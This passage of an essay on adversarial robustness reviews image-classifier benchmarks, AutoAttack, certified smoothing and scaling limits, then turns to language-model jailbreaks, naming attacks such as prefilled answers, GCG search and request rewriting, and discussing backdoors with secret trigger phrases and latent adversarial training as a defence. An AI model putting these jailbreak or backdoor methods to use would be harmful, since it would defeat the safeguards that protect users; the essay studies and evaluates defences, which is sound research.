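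Real pictures may not behave like this, so Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on CIFAR-10. They limited the attacker to L∞ changes of up to 4/255, L1 changes of up to about 7.8 (enough to turn about eight of the 3,072 values from dark to bright), or rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to 3 pixels. The table gives accuracy when the attacker can use whichever of two kinds of change works on each picture.

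| Training | Attacker uses L∞ or L1 | Attacker uses L∞ or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Against the other kind only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Against the worse of the two for each picture | 61.1% | 65.7% |

The network trained against L∞ changes scored 71.0% when the attacker was limited to the L∞ ball, so giving the attacker the extra option lowered its score by more than 50 points. Robustness did carry over in the opposite direction, since the network trained against L1 changes still scored 53.4% against L∞ ones.

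Training against both kinds of change works better, but error is usually 5 to 10 points higher than for a network that has to resist only one kind. The compute needed for training also grows in proportion to the number of kinds. An attacker can mix the kinds too. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a partial rotation and shift with a partial L∞ change, accuracy fell from the 65.7% in the table to 56.0%.

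The MNIST networks give one reason why robustness carries over so badly. Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of a network trained against L∞ changes treats any pixel value below ε as black. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an L∞ attacker can't raise them past the threshold. The network got 91.4% of digits right under L∞ attacks. But an attacker with an L1 or L2 budget can push a few pixels past the threshold, and accuracy fell to 6.8% when the attacker could choose among all three norms. This thresholding works for one norm on one data set, and we learn little from it about how to recognize digits.

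### Attacks that the trainer did not foresee

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, ran a larger comparison on 100 ImageNet classes. They used changes bounded in the L∞, L2 and L1 norms, changes to a picture's JPEG-compressed form, and elastic changes, which warp the picture. Training against large elastic changes made networks better at resisting those changes but generally worse at resisting every other kind. Compared with L∞ training, L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy under L∞ attacks and higher accuracy under all the others.

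Gilmer and colleagues had suggested testing defenses on families of changes that the trainer had held back. The same group did this in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), with attacks that include adversarially chosen fog, snow and Gabor noise, a texture of striped patches. The score for an attack A is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

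where Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack at each of six sizes, and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against that same attack achieved. A score of 100 means that the network resists the attack as well as networks that trained on it. The last column of the table averages the scores for L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor attacks, none of which the networks had met in training.

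| Training (ε on the 0-to-255 scale) | Clean accuracy | Score against L∞ | Average score against unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

These results give some support to the original hope that robustness inside the norm ball would extend outside it. A network trained on L∞ changes of up to 4 lost less than three points of clean accuracy and tripled its average score against attacks it had never seen. L2 training did even better, and helped against every unforeseen attack except fog.

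But the transfer is partial, and it peaks early as ε increases. Between ε = 4 and ε = 16, the score against L∞ attacks rises from 72.1 to 89.1, while the average score against unforeseen attacks falls by almost five points, a decline that measuring only L∞ robustness would miss. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) describes such failures as overfitting to the type of perturbation used in training. Training against L∞ and L2 changes together took twice the computing power of L2 training and raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9. Networks trained directly on an attack scored above 80 against it.

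Some methods without any adversarial training also helped a little. AugMix, which blends several simple random alterations of each training picture, raised the average score of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2. It raised clean accuracy too, from 94.2% to 95.1%. That is a much smaller gain in robustness than adversarial training gives, but it costs nothing on ordinary pictures. (Clean accuracy is higher here than in the table because these networks trained on all of ImageNet.)

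### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

Pictures can also be altered without an attacker. The benchmarks CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C consist of ordinary test pictures with common corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog or changed contrast, at several levels of severity. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improves accuracy on all the kinds of noise and many kinds of blur but reduces it on fog and changed contrast. Under the most severe change of contrast, adversarial training reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures from 85.66% to 55.29%.

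In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial training may teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely more on gradual changes across the picture. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns of different widths. Wide waves (low frequencies) carry the gradual changes, and narrow waves (high frequencies) carry the fine detail. Random noise adds all frequencies equally, many kinds of blur mostly remove fine detail, and fog and contrast changes mostly alter the low frequencies. The proposal would explain why adversarial training helps with noise and blur but hurts with fog and contrast.

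They tested this by adding one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with the same L2 norm. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained network made far fewer errors at high frequencies but more than the ordinary one at the very lowest. When they added noise that contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

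Another experiment is better evidence of cause. Researchers put a filter that removes fine, high-frequency detail in front of a network that had no adversarial training. Its results improved on noise and blur and worsened on fog and contrast. Removing this detail alone therefore produced much the same pattern of gains and losses as adversarial training.

The account also clearly fails for fog. It implies that training on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog should make a network resist fog, just as training on noise makes it resist noise. When Yin and colleagues tried this, accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The network did become more robust to single low-frequency waves, but fog is more than a mix of frequencies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) also found, in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, that which frequencies matter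 to a network depends on the data set, the training method and the architecture.

Yin and colleagues got their best overall results on CIFAR-10-C from AutoAugment, a varied set of image alterations that its designers had chosen to raise clean accuracy. It improved robustness to nearly every corruption. Training on varied images prepared models for these corruptions better than training on the worst case of a single kind of change.

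### New pictures that nobody altered

Corruption benchmarks still consist of pictures that a computer has altered. A natural distribution shift is a difference between sets of real pictures, such as the one between CIFAR-10 and the later CIFAR-10.1. Networks with higher accuracy on the original test set usually do better on the new one too, so a fair comparison has to separate robustness from ordinary skill. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) does this with two measures. Effective robustness is

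$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

where β gives the accuracy on the new pictures that is typical of ordinary networks with the same accuracy on the old ones. Relative robustness is the change in accuracy on the new pictures that an intervention, such as a special training method, brings about.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, so evaluating it requires both effective and relative robustness. Suppose an ordinary network scores 76% on the old pictures and 63% on the new ones, and adversarial training changes these scores to 58% and 47%. Ordinary networks that score 58% on the old pictures typically score 44% on the new ones, so the adversarially trained network has an effective robustness of +3 points. But its relative robustness is −16 points, so the ordinary network is better for classifying the new pictures.

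The paper compared 204 networks. Few had positive values on both measures and none had large values on both, even among networks trained specifically to be robust. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) also cites evidence that robustness to artificial changes does not necessarily bring robustness to natural ones. These measurements date from 2020 or earlier, so the size of the effects may differ in current networks.

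### Errors that the metric rewards

Robust accuracy can also mislead inside the ball. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied pictures whose true label has changed although the classifier's answer has not. The problem arises as follows:

1. A tester takes a picture x with the true label y and considers all pictures within ε of it.
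2. The test assumes that each of those pictures also has the label y.
3. Suppose one of them, x*, looks to people like a member of another class.
4. A classifier that answers y at x* passes the test and is wrong. A classifier that answers as people do fails the test and is right.

A classifier that gives every input the same answer is robust to any perturbation, but useless. Rounding pixel values makes MNIST networks robust to L∞ changes, but it can also remove differences that matter. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to a person but become identical after rounding erases the grey strokes that distinguish them.

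Their example with two concentric spheres separates the two kinds of error and shows that testing for only one would miss the other. The classifier measures a point's distance from the center using only 490 of the 500 dimensions, yet it is right on nearly 100% of a finite test set. An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and increase only the 10 ignored coordinates until the point lies on the outer sphere. This changes the right answer but not the classifier's, and for a typical point it takes an L2 change of about 0.7. Points on the outer sphere have the opposite weakness. An attacker can shrink the coordinates the classifier uses and increase the ignored ones, which changes the classifier's answer while the point stays on the outer sphere.

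To find such cases on MNIST, Jacobsen and colleagues took a test digit and searched the training set for the closest picture of a different digit, trying rotations, shifts and resizing. They then changed the test digit to look more like that picture. In the L0 version they changed only the groups of pixels needed to alter the digit, an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels. In the L∞ version they changed every pixel by up to 0.3, the usual limit. They made 100 pictures of each kind and had 40 people judge them.

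| What people saw | L0 changes | L∞ changes of up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% agreed on a new digit | 48 | 14 |
| At least 70% agreed on the original digit | 34 | 74 |
| No such agreement | 18 | 12 |

On unmodified digits, every judge gave the right label for 98 of 100 pictures. If the judges' most common answer decides, without the 70% threshold, the attacks changed the digit in 55 and 21 cases. So even at the ε that researchers had used for years, on the data set they considered closest to solved, the original labels were wrong for some pictures in the ball. This is compatible with Goodfellow's lecture, where the nearest different digit was 0.76 away in L∞, because he measured the distance to another picture in the data set. People can start to see a different digit well before the altered picture reaches that one. Yang and colleagues' proof that an accurate and robust classifier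 exists has the same limitation, since the nearest class in pixel distance may not be the one that people see.

The paper also claims that robust training makes networks more prone to these errors, but the evidence for that is weaker. Jacobsen and colleagues tested several networks on the pictures that had changed people's answers. On the 55 L0 pictures, an ordinary network agreed with people 54% of the time (about 30 pictures), and a network designed to resist L0 changes agreed 38% of the time (about 21). The network adversarially trained against L∞ changes agreed 56% of the time, so it was no worse than the ordinary one. On the 21 successful L∞ pictures, neither the ordinary network nor the L∞-trained one agreed with people on any. Ordinary networks make these errors too, but robust training uses a score that rewards them.

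Photographs are harder to test this way, because comparing them pixel by pixel is less meaningful. Jacobsen and colleagues give one ImageNet example, a tennis ball next to a strawberry. An imperceptible change to the picture had an L2 size of 24.3, while removing the tennis ball had a size of 23.2. A network that ignores every L2 change of up to 24.3 would also have to ignore the ball's removal. A smaller ε avoids this error but excludes some changes that no one can see. A separate ε for each picture might help, but finding it would require knowing where people's answers change, which is the problem the norm ball was meant to avoid.

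### A wider meaning of robustness

Gilmer and Hendrycks, in their 2019 comment on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, asked researchers who study adversarial examples to broaden their definition of robustness. Yin and colleagues, including Gilmer, similarly argued that training does not favour patterns that persist when conditions change. Their ImageNet networks reached more than 50% accuracy from fine detail alone, which they think is probably related to the features in the relabelling experiment. On this view, an attacker in the norm ball is one of many things that can disturb the patterns a network relies on, along with weather, cameras and image compression.

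An example that Yin and colleagues take from earlier research supports the wider definition. Someone alters MNIST so that the position of a single pixel gives away the digit. A network trained on these images would do badly without the pixel. Norm-bounded attacks detect reliance on faint patterns, but if the pixel is white on a black background, an L∞ attacker with a limit of 0.3 can't remove it. The pixel is therefore a robust feature by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, and adversarial training under that limit would have no reason to discard it.

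Defenders can reply that a narrow problem may still reveal a mechanism with a wider reach, as Goodfellow's footnote on basic research implies. Work on frequencies supports this reply. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations of ordinary networks consist mostly of high frequencies, and that adversarial training shifts them towards lower ones. This shift also changes how the networks cope with noise, blur, fog and contrast. The frequency explanation, which began with small perturbations or at least included them, made correct predictions about images that no attacker had altered, although adversarial training did as much harm as good on some of them.

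But the filter that removes fine detail produced the same pattern without a norm ball, so researchers who started from noise and blur could have reached this explanation too. The reply also justifies only research that looks for a mechanism, not papers whose evidence is higher robust accuracy. Robust accuracy can rise while the network gets worse at resisting everything else, or because the network has stopped responding to a change that matters.

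## Was the test problem tractable, and does the lesson carry to language models?

Robust accuracy captures only a narrow property, but such a property can still be worth studying if researchers can measure it reliably. Defenders of the norm ball relied on robust accuracy to show who was making progress, but for the first several years it mostly didn't.

### Why early scores were wrong

The rule is precise, but checking it exactly is usually impractical. A typical unit in a neural network either passes on its input or outputs zero. If the set of active units is fixed, the network is a linear function, and the worst point in the ball is easy to find. But changing the picture can switch units on or off. If 300 units can switch independently within the ball, there are 2³⁰⁰ patterns to consider, a number with 91 digits. Schwinn and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that exact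 checking is NP-hard in most practical cases.

Researchers therefore try to trap the true figure between two others. Accuracy under attack gives an upper limit, and certificates give a lower one. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no error exists near a particular picture, so the true accuracy can't be lower than the share of pictures that have one:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true accuracy in the ball} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

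If an attack fools a network on 40 of 100 pictures and the network is certified robust on 30 of the rest, its true robust accuracy is between 30% and 60%.

Most certification methods could not handle large networks, so most papers reported only accuracy under attack. That figure depends on the attacker's skill, and the attacker was usually the defense's designer, who had little reason to want the attack to work. A failed attack may mean that the network is robust, or only that the attack was poor. Some defenses leave the network's errors in place but make the gradient useless for finding them, which researchers call gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues concluded in 2019 that running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because people had tuned those attacks against older defenses. They asked designers to try as hard as they could to break their own defenses, using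 attacks adapted to them.

Carlini and colleagues cited 17 papers to support their claim that most proposed defenses soon turned out to have faulty or incomplete evaluations. According to Schwinn and colleagues, critics could often expose these flaws using only standard attacks that already existed when the defense came out.

The clear rule did help people catch these mistakes, because it allowed simple checks. For example, an attacker with a larger limit should do at least as much damage. An attacker with no limit should always win, since he can replace the picture with a different one, so a defense that still scores well against him shows that something is wrong with the test.

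### A standard attack and a public table

AutoAttack made these evaluations routine. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, combines four attacks and fixes their settings in advance, so nobody can weaken the test by tuning it badly. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step sizes automatically. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can work when gradient masking makes the others fail.

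A network gets credit for a picture only if it withstands all four attacks. Suppose two attacks each leave a network with 60% accuracy. The combined score is also 60% if they succeed on exactly the same pictures, but 20% if they succeed on entirely different ones. Croce and Hein found defenses on which some of their attacks failed dramatically, but at least one always worked well.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defenses by their scores on this test. It also accepts results from attacks that outsiders adapt to a particular defense, and it uses the lowest accuracy anyone has found as that defense's result. A copy of the table on Carlini's website has a column for that figure next to the AutoAttack score, and another that warns when the AutoAttack result may be unreliable. By 2022 the site listed more than 120 defenses, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically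 Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Researchers in other areas now use AutoAttack as a ready-made tool. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it to measure network robustness in a study of privacy.

The standard test did not end mistaken claims. In his 2024 talk, Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defense published that year at a leading computer security conference. The network was 92% accurate on clean pictures. The designers' own attack raised its accuracy to 100% on the pictures tested, and they should have realized from this that their attack was broken. After Carlini changed one character of the code, accuracy under attack was about 5%.

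The problem became measurable, but only about seven years after Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples. Researchers needed a precise definition, but they also had to build a strong attack, persuade others to use it, and maintain a public record of the results.

### Slow gains at a rising cost

The best published scores on CIFAR-10 for L∞ changes of up to 8/255 have risen by about 28 points since the paper by Mądry and colleagues, whose result was still the main reference point in 2018. The table lists some notable results from this period.

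| Year | Network | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 45.8% | Twenty gradient steps |
| 2019 | TRADES | 56.6% | Many gradient steps |
| 2019 | TRADES with 500,000 unlabelled pictures | 63.1% | Chosen by the researchers |
| 2023 | Adversarial training with 50 million synthetic pictures | 70.69% | AutoAttack |
| 2023 | The same approach with a modified architecture | 71.07% | AutoAttack |
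| 2024 | A larger network with 300 million synthetic pictures | 73.71% | AutoAttack |

The older scores would probably be somewhat lower under AutoAttack, so the total gain may be a little larger than it looks. The last three figures come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which also set the last of these records. That record still appears to stand in 2026. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tested ten networks from RobustBench, still gives the older 70.69% as the state of the art.

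Carlini has given the best-known pessimistic assessments of this record. His slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022) compare the field with image generation, where results improved enormously between 2014 and 2022, and with cryptography. By his account, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used method of encrypting data with a secret key, was "basically perfect" less than six years after work on it began. After more than six years, researchers on adversarial examples were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break. He did think the field had become very good at evaluating defenses when people tried hard.

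In the 2024 talk to AI alignment researchers, he counted over nine thousand papers in ten years and reported "very limited progress". He showed a graph of the best CIFAR-10 scores. When AutoAttack came out in 2020, the scores seemed on track to reach about 90% by the time of the talk, but he said they had plateaued.

"Plateau" is a little strong, because progress slowed markedly but did not stop. Scores rose by more than seventeen points in two years, passing 63% in 2019, and then by only about ten points in the next five years. The comparison with AES is also less damning than it sounds. Cipher designers can choose any function that is fast and hard to reverse without the key, whereas a classifier has to agree with people about what is in a picture, and nobody can write that requirement down.

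The amount of data and computing power behind the gains is a better reason for pessimism. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on about 6,000 times as many distinct images as the CIFAR-10 training set contains, using diffusion models to generate the extra ones. Schmidt and colleagues had shown in theory that robustness should need more data, so the gains fit an explanation. But raising scores with more data and computing power is different from finding out why networks fail.

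### How far scaling could go

Bartoldson and colleagues measured what each increase in resources bought. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million pictures of several levels of quality, and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants they estimated from the results, and B and E are larger when the synthetic pictures are less realistic. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but neither reduces E.

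The formula predicted the loss on data sets left out of the fitting. It also showed that the previous record holder was too large for its amount of data. With the same computing budget, a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million reached 71.59%, about one percentage point above the old record. Results like this require everyone to use the same score, so they support the claim that the norm ball makes progress measurable.

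The formula also implies that accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfectly realistic synthetic pictures and unlimited computing power. Getting close to this limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. Training the record network took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations. The exact limit is uncertain because the prediction extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose best scores were near 70%. A new training method could also follow a different curve.

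### Pictures that stop showing their label

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some of the remaining errors were not really errors. Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test pictures. Three members of the team labelled these pictures without first seeing the originals, and rated their confidence in each answer as high or low. GPT-4, a language model that can process images, also labelled them.

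People often failed too. Their average accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals. If they had labelled all the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would have averaged 90.46%, close to the limit the formula predicted.

The team called a picture valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had apparently produced a recognizable object of another class. The rest were ambiguous. If the rule is right, the assumption that every picture in the norm ball keeps its original label is wrong for about 7% of the benchmark, and a network with human vision would fail on those pictures.

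| Group | All 10,000 pictures | Without the invalid pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Network's correct answers plus people's average on the rest | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The record score is 26 points below perfect, but the network trails people by about 17 points on either version of the test. Carlini's claim that any five-year-old could solve the problem is true of the cat that a network labels guacamole, but not of every picture in the benchmark.

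The revised scores still favor the network, because nobody checked the 7,371 pictures it classified "correctly". Some of those may no longer match their original label, in which case the network got credit for excessive invariance. Removing only the pictures it got wrong can only raise its score. The labellers were three members of the research team, and the human score doesn't measure how well people would do against attacks designed for human vision. The study gives good evidence that the benchmark contains invalid pictures, but only a rough idea of how many.

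Jacobsen and colleagues had found the same weakness in MNIST in 2019, but on CIFAR-10 it became important only as networks improved. Tiny changes that leave the picture looking the same fool an ordinary network, whereas an attacker has to make more meaningful changes to fool a robust one. Progress on the toy problem therefore weakened the assumption that had made it easy to score, which was that the allowed changes don't alter what the picture shows.

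### A guarantee from an image generator

The most surprising progress, in Carlini's view, was in certified robustness on ImageNet. The method builds on randomized smoothing, in which a classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of a picture. If an attacker shifts the picture slightly, the new set of noisy copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so the shares of the vote can change only by a limited amount. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer can't change within an L2 distance of

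$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the shares of the vote for the two most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, a vote of 90% to 10% guarantees the answer for any change of up to 0.64. A vote of 60% to 40% guarantees it only up to about 0.13. The tester has to estimate the votes from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

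The method works well only if the classifier can recognize very noisy pictures, and training for that usually lowers accuracy on clean ones. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, first removed the noise with a diffusion model, which already learns to do this in training. They set the model to the noise level of each noisy copy, ran it once, and gave the cleaned picture to an ordinary high-accuracy classifier. For the ImageNet results, they downloaded both networks and did no further training.

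| L2 limit on ImageNet | Best earlier certified accuracy in their comparison | With the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 1.5 | 39.8% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 23.4% | 13.1% |

The gain is large at small limits and disappears at larger ones, perhaps because heavy noise destroys so much of the picture that the diffusion model has to generate new details. An L2 limit of 0.5, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, changes each value by only about a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Certification also took 10,000 noisy copies of every picture.

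Carlini's slides present the result as a contest between six years of researchers training robust networks and "one diffusion model". The paper says that the method needs no new technical ideas beyond those of earlier work. The main ingredient, the diffusion model, came from people who wanted to generate pictures, which counts against the claim that the toy problem would lead researchers to better networks. Diffusion models also supplied the training data behind the CIFAR-10 records. But smoothing and its proof came from work on the norm ball, and they turned an image generator into a defense with a guarantee. The example supports a modest version of the basic-science argument, in which a formal problem helps people recognize a useful tool when somebody else builds it.

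### What changes with language models

Many of the same researchers now work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A common attack on these models is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Rando and colleagues argue that such problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than norm-bounded robustness, and Schwinn and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion.

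| What a tester needs | Image classifier in the norm ball | Language model and harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of failure | A wrong label | A harmful answer, on which people can disagree |
| A limit on the attacker | Each pixel value changes by at most 8/255 | Usually none, and some attackers may also retrain the model |
| A strong automatic attack | Follow the gradient | Search through possible texts, which skilled people often do better by hand |
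| A way to notice a bad test | An attacker without limits should always win | Automatic attacks can fail even without limits |
| A fixed target | A published network | Often a private system that its owner may change without notice |

Attacks on language models lack a limit on the input because the attacker's goal is different. An image label is wrong only in relation to the picture, so if an attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the model answers "dog", the model has made no error. The norm ball excludes such replacements. A recipe for a weapon is harmful whatever the user typed, so researchers have no obvious reason to exclude any input. But some successful attacks are trivial. If a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the answer contains harmful text but no new information.

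Attackers also can't follow the slope of the loss in text as they can in images, because pixel values can change by tiny amounts and words can't. Searching every possibility isn't feasible either, since a 20-token passage drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions. Schwinn and colleagues report that automatic attacks often fail even against undefended models, while attacks that combined human-written prompts with automatic search succeeded nearly every time. Researchers who rely on automatic attacks alone will therefore overestimate robustness, as the designers of image defenses did before AutoAttack.

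Scoring is also harder for language models. Testers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. The judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, or the attack may fool the judge as well as its target. If a defense includes a filter that resembles the judge, it can score almost perfectly and still miss the harmful answers that the judge misses. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score but be useless, so testers must also measure helpfulness over an open-ended range of tasks.

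Rando and colleagues find the same loss of clarity in other areas. "Unlearning", for example, once meant removing the influence of one training example, so that the result matched a network trained without it. For language models it often means removing a whole subject, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, while keeping the rest of biology, and nobody has an exact test for that.

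Carlini gives the practical consequence in his talk. He says that he could tell within two days whether a defense for an image classifier works, but he doesn't think that anyone in the world can do this for a language model. (He allows that defending text may turn out to be easier, since text has far fewer dimensions than a picture. The trouble is that no one would be sure.)

### More toy problems, or fewer?

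Rando and colleagues and Schwinn and colleagues both conclude that the field needs simpler problems. Schwinn and colleagues recommend testing each type of harm separately, because a single total may combine toxic language with copyright violations, which some developers never tried to prevent. They also want leaderboards like RobustBench and more work on open models, which other groups can retest. Rando and colleagues mention possible toy problems for jailbreaks, such as one where the attacker may add only a fixed-length prefix.

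They use the norm ball as their model of a good problem, although they also call it largely unsolved after a decade. These positions are consistent if a toy problem is meant to help people find out when they are wrong. On images, critics could refute a bad defense, and everyone could see when progress slowed. Language models lack a shared score, so the equivalent failures may go unnoticed, which in this respect strengthens the case for toy problems.

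The case is weaker for hoping that a clear problem will lead to solutions. Schwinn and colleagues blame the earlier lack of progress on a narrow focus on benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation. A new leaderboard could encourage the same habits, and researchers working on CIFAR-10 fooled themselves for years despite having a precise rule. Limiting attacks to a fixed-length prefix would give language-model researchers a precise rule, but not an attack as strong as gradient descent is on images or an objective way to recognize harm.

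Rando and colleagues also argue that if researchers can't solve carefully limited, formal problems, they have little hope of solving the broader ones. That follows only if the formal problem is easier than the real one in every important respect. The norm ball gives the attacker complete knowledge of the network and control over every pixel, and Carlini himself suspects that this was too hard. A company that runs a chatbot can hide its model, filter the answers and close accounts. Rando and colleagues accept that such layers have protected users, but they object that complicated, secret systems are hard to test and that making failures rare is different from preventing them. This is a fair warning about what anyone can prove, but it doesn't show that the norm ball is a necessary step toward a safer chatbot.

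Carlini, however, advised alignment researchers to choose problems that do not contain the adversarial example problem, because otherwise "you're going to lose". If he is right, norm-ball research is most useful as a warning about which guarantees not to depend on.

### A norm ball inside a language model

Latent adversarial training, a defense for language models, uses almost the same method as the toy problem. Each layer of a language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its activations. These numbers can change by tiny amounts, so gradient methods work on them even though they don't work well on words. The attacker changes the activations within a norm ball and leaves the text alone.

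Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version. Let f be the early part of the model, which turns a prompt x into activations, and g the rest of it. For each harmful request they have a harmless answer y and a harmful answer ỹ. The attacker looks for the small change that makes the harmful answer most likely:

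$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big)$$

The trainer then adjusts the model to give the harmless answer in spite of that change:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum L\big(g(f(x)+\delta^*),\, y\big)$$

The attack is projected gradient descent, as in the image work of Mądry and colleagues. In the jailbreak experiments, it changes only the prompt's activations, at four layers at once, each with its own L2 limit. The researchers also train the model on harmless conversations to preserve its ordinary abilities.

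They tested three versions of Llama-3-8B-instruct, an open model from Meta: the original, one with ordinary training to refuse harmful requests, and one that added latent adversarial training and a similar method that perturbs the numerical representation of the input tokens. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded and each version's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test.

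| Test | Original | Refusal training | Refusal and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automatic search (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Automatic search (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus automatic search | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
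| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

None of these attacks changes the activations directly, so the robustness did carry over from the norm ball to text. That is better than the image results might suggest, since training image networks for one norm often left them exposed to another. In a related experiment on Llama-2, the method did as well as or better than an earlier defense on nearly every measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. The earlier defense had to search for attacks made of words during training, which takes a lot of computation.

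The evaluation has the weaknesses that Rando and colleagues describe. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimate from reading the answers that in some cases most of the "successes" were false positives, which would make the attacks look stronger than they were. But an attack that people adapted to this defense might do better than those in the table. The researchers managed to jailbreak the model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

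Latent adversarial training also helped with backdoors, in which someone trains a model to behave harmfully whenever a secret phrase appears. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five such models for harmless behavior using rough guesses at the phrase, then scored the answers with a separate model that gives higher numbers to safer text. When the real phrase appeared, average scores were between −12.7 and 0.6 after ordinary preference training and between 0.7 and 3.8 after latent adversarial training. In four of the models, the latter score was within a point of the score without the phrase, but in the fifth it was 0.7 with the phrase and 4.1 without it. This case is interesting for the basic-science argument because searching the activations allowed the researchers to train against the harmful behavior without finding the phrase that causes it.

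The results on unlearning were weaker. Sheshadri and colleagues removed knowledge about biology and hacking from a model, then retrained it on only two examples of the removed material for up to 20 steps. On average, the retraining restored 74.7% of the lost performance without latent adversarial training and 59.9% with it, so most of the knowledge was still easy to recover.

An L2 ball is harder to interpret in activations than in pixels. A person can see whether an altered picture still fits its label, but nobody can tell which text, if any, altered activations correspond to. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the size of the ball by trying several values, and found that the results depended on the size and on which layers they perturbed. If the ball is too large, it may contain activations like those of a harmless request, and the model would learn to refuse that request too. They found little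 of this in their tests, where the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, but they tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Rando and colleagues list the method among defenses whose security nobody can formally analyze or quantify. In the norm ball for images, a failed attack could at least count as evidence about a stated set of inputs. With this method, the trainer searches a different set from the one a user can reach, so robustness in the activations is not certain to carry over to text and has to be tested there.

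## What did the focus on this problem cost?

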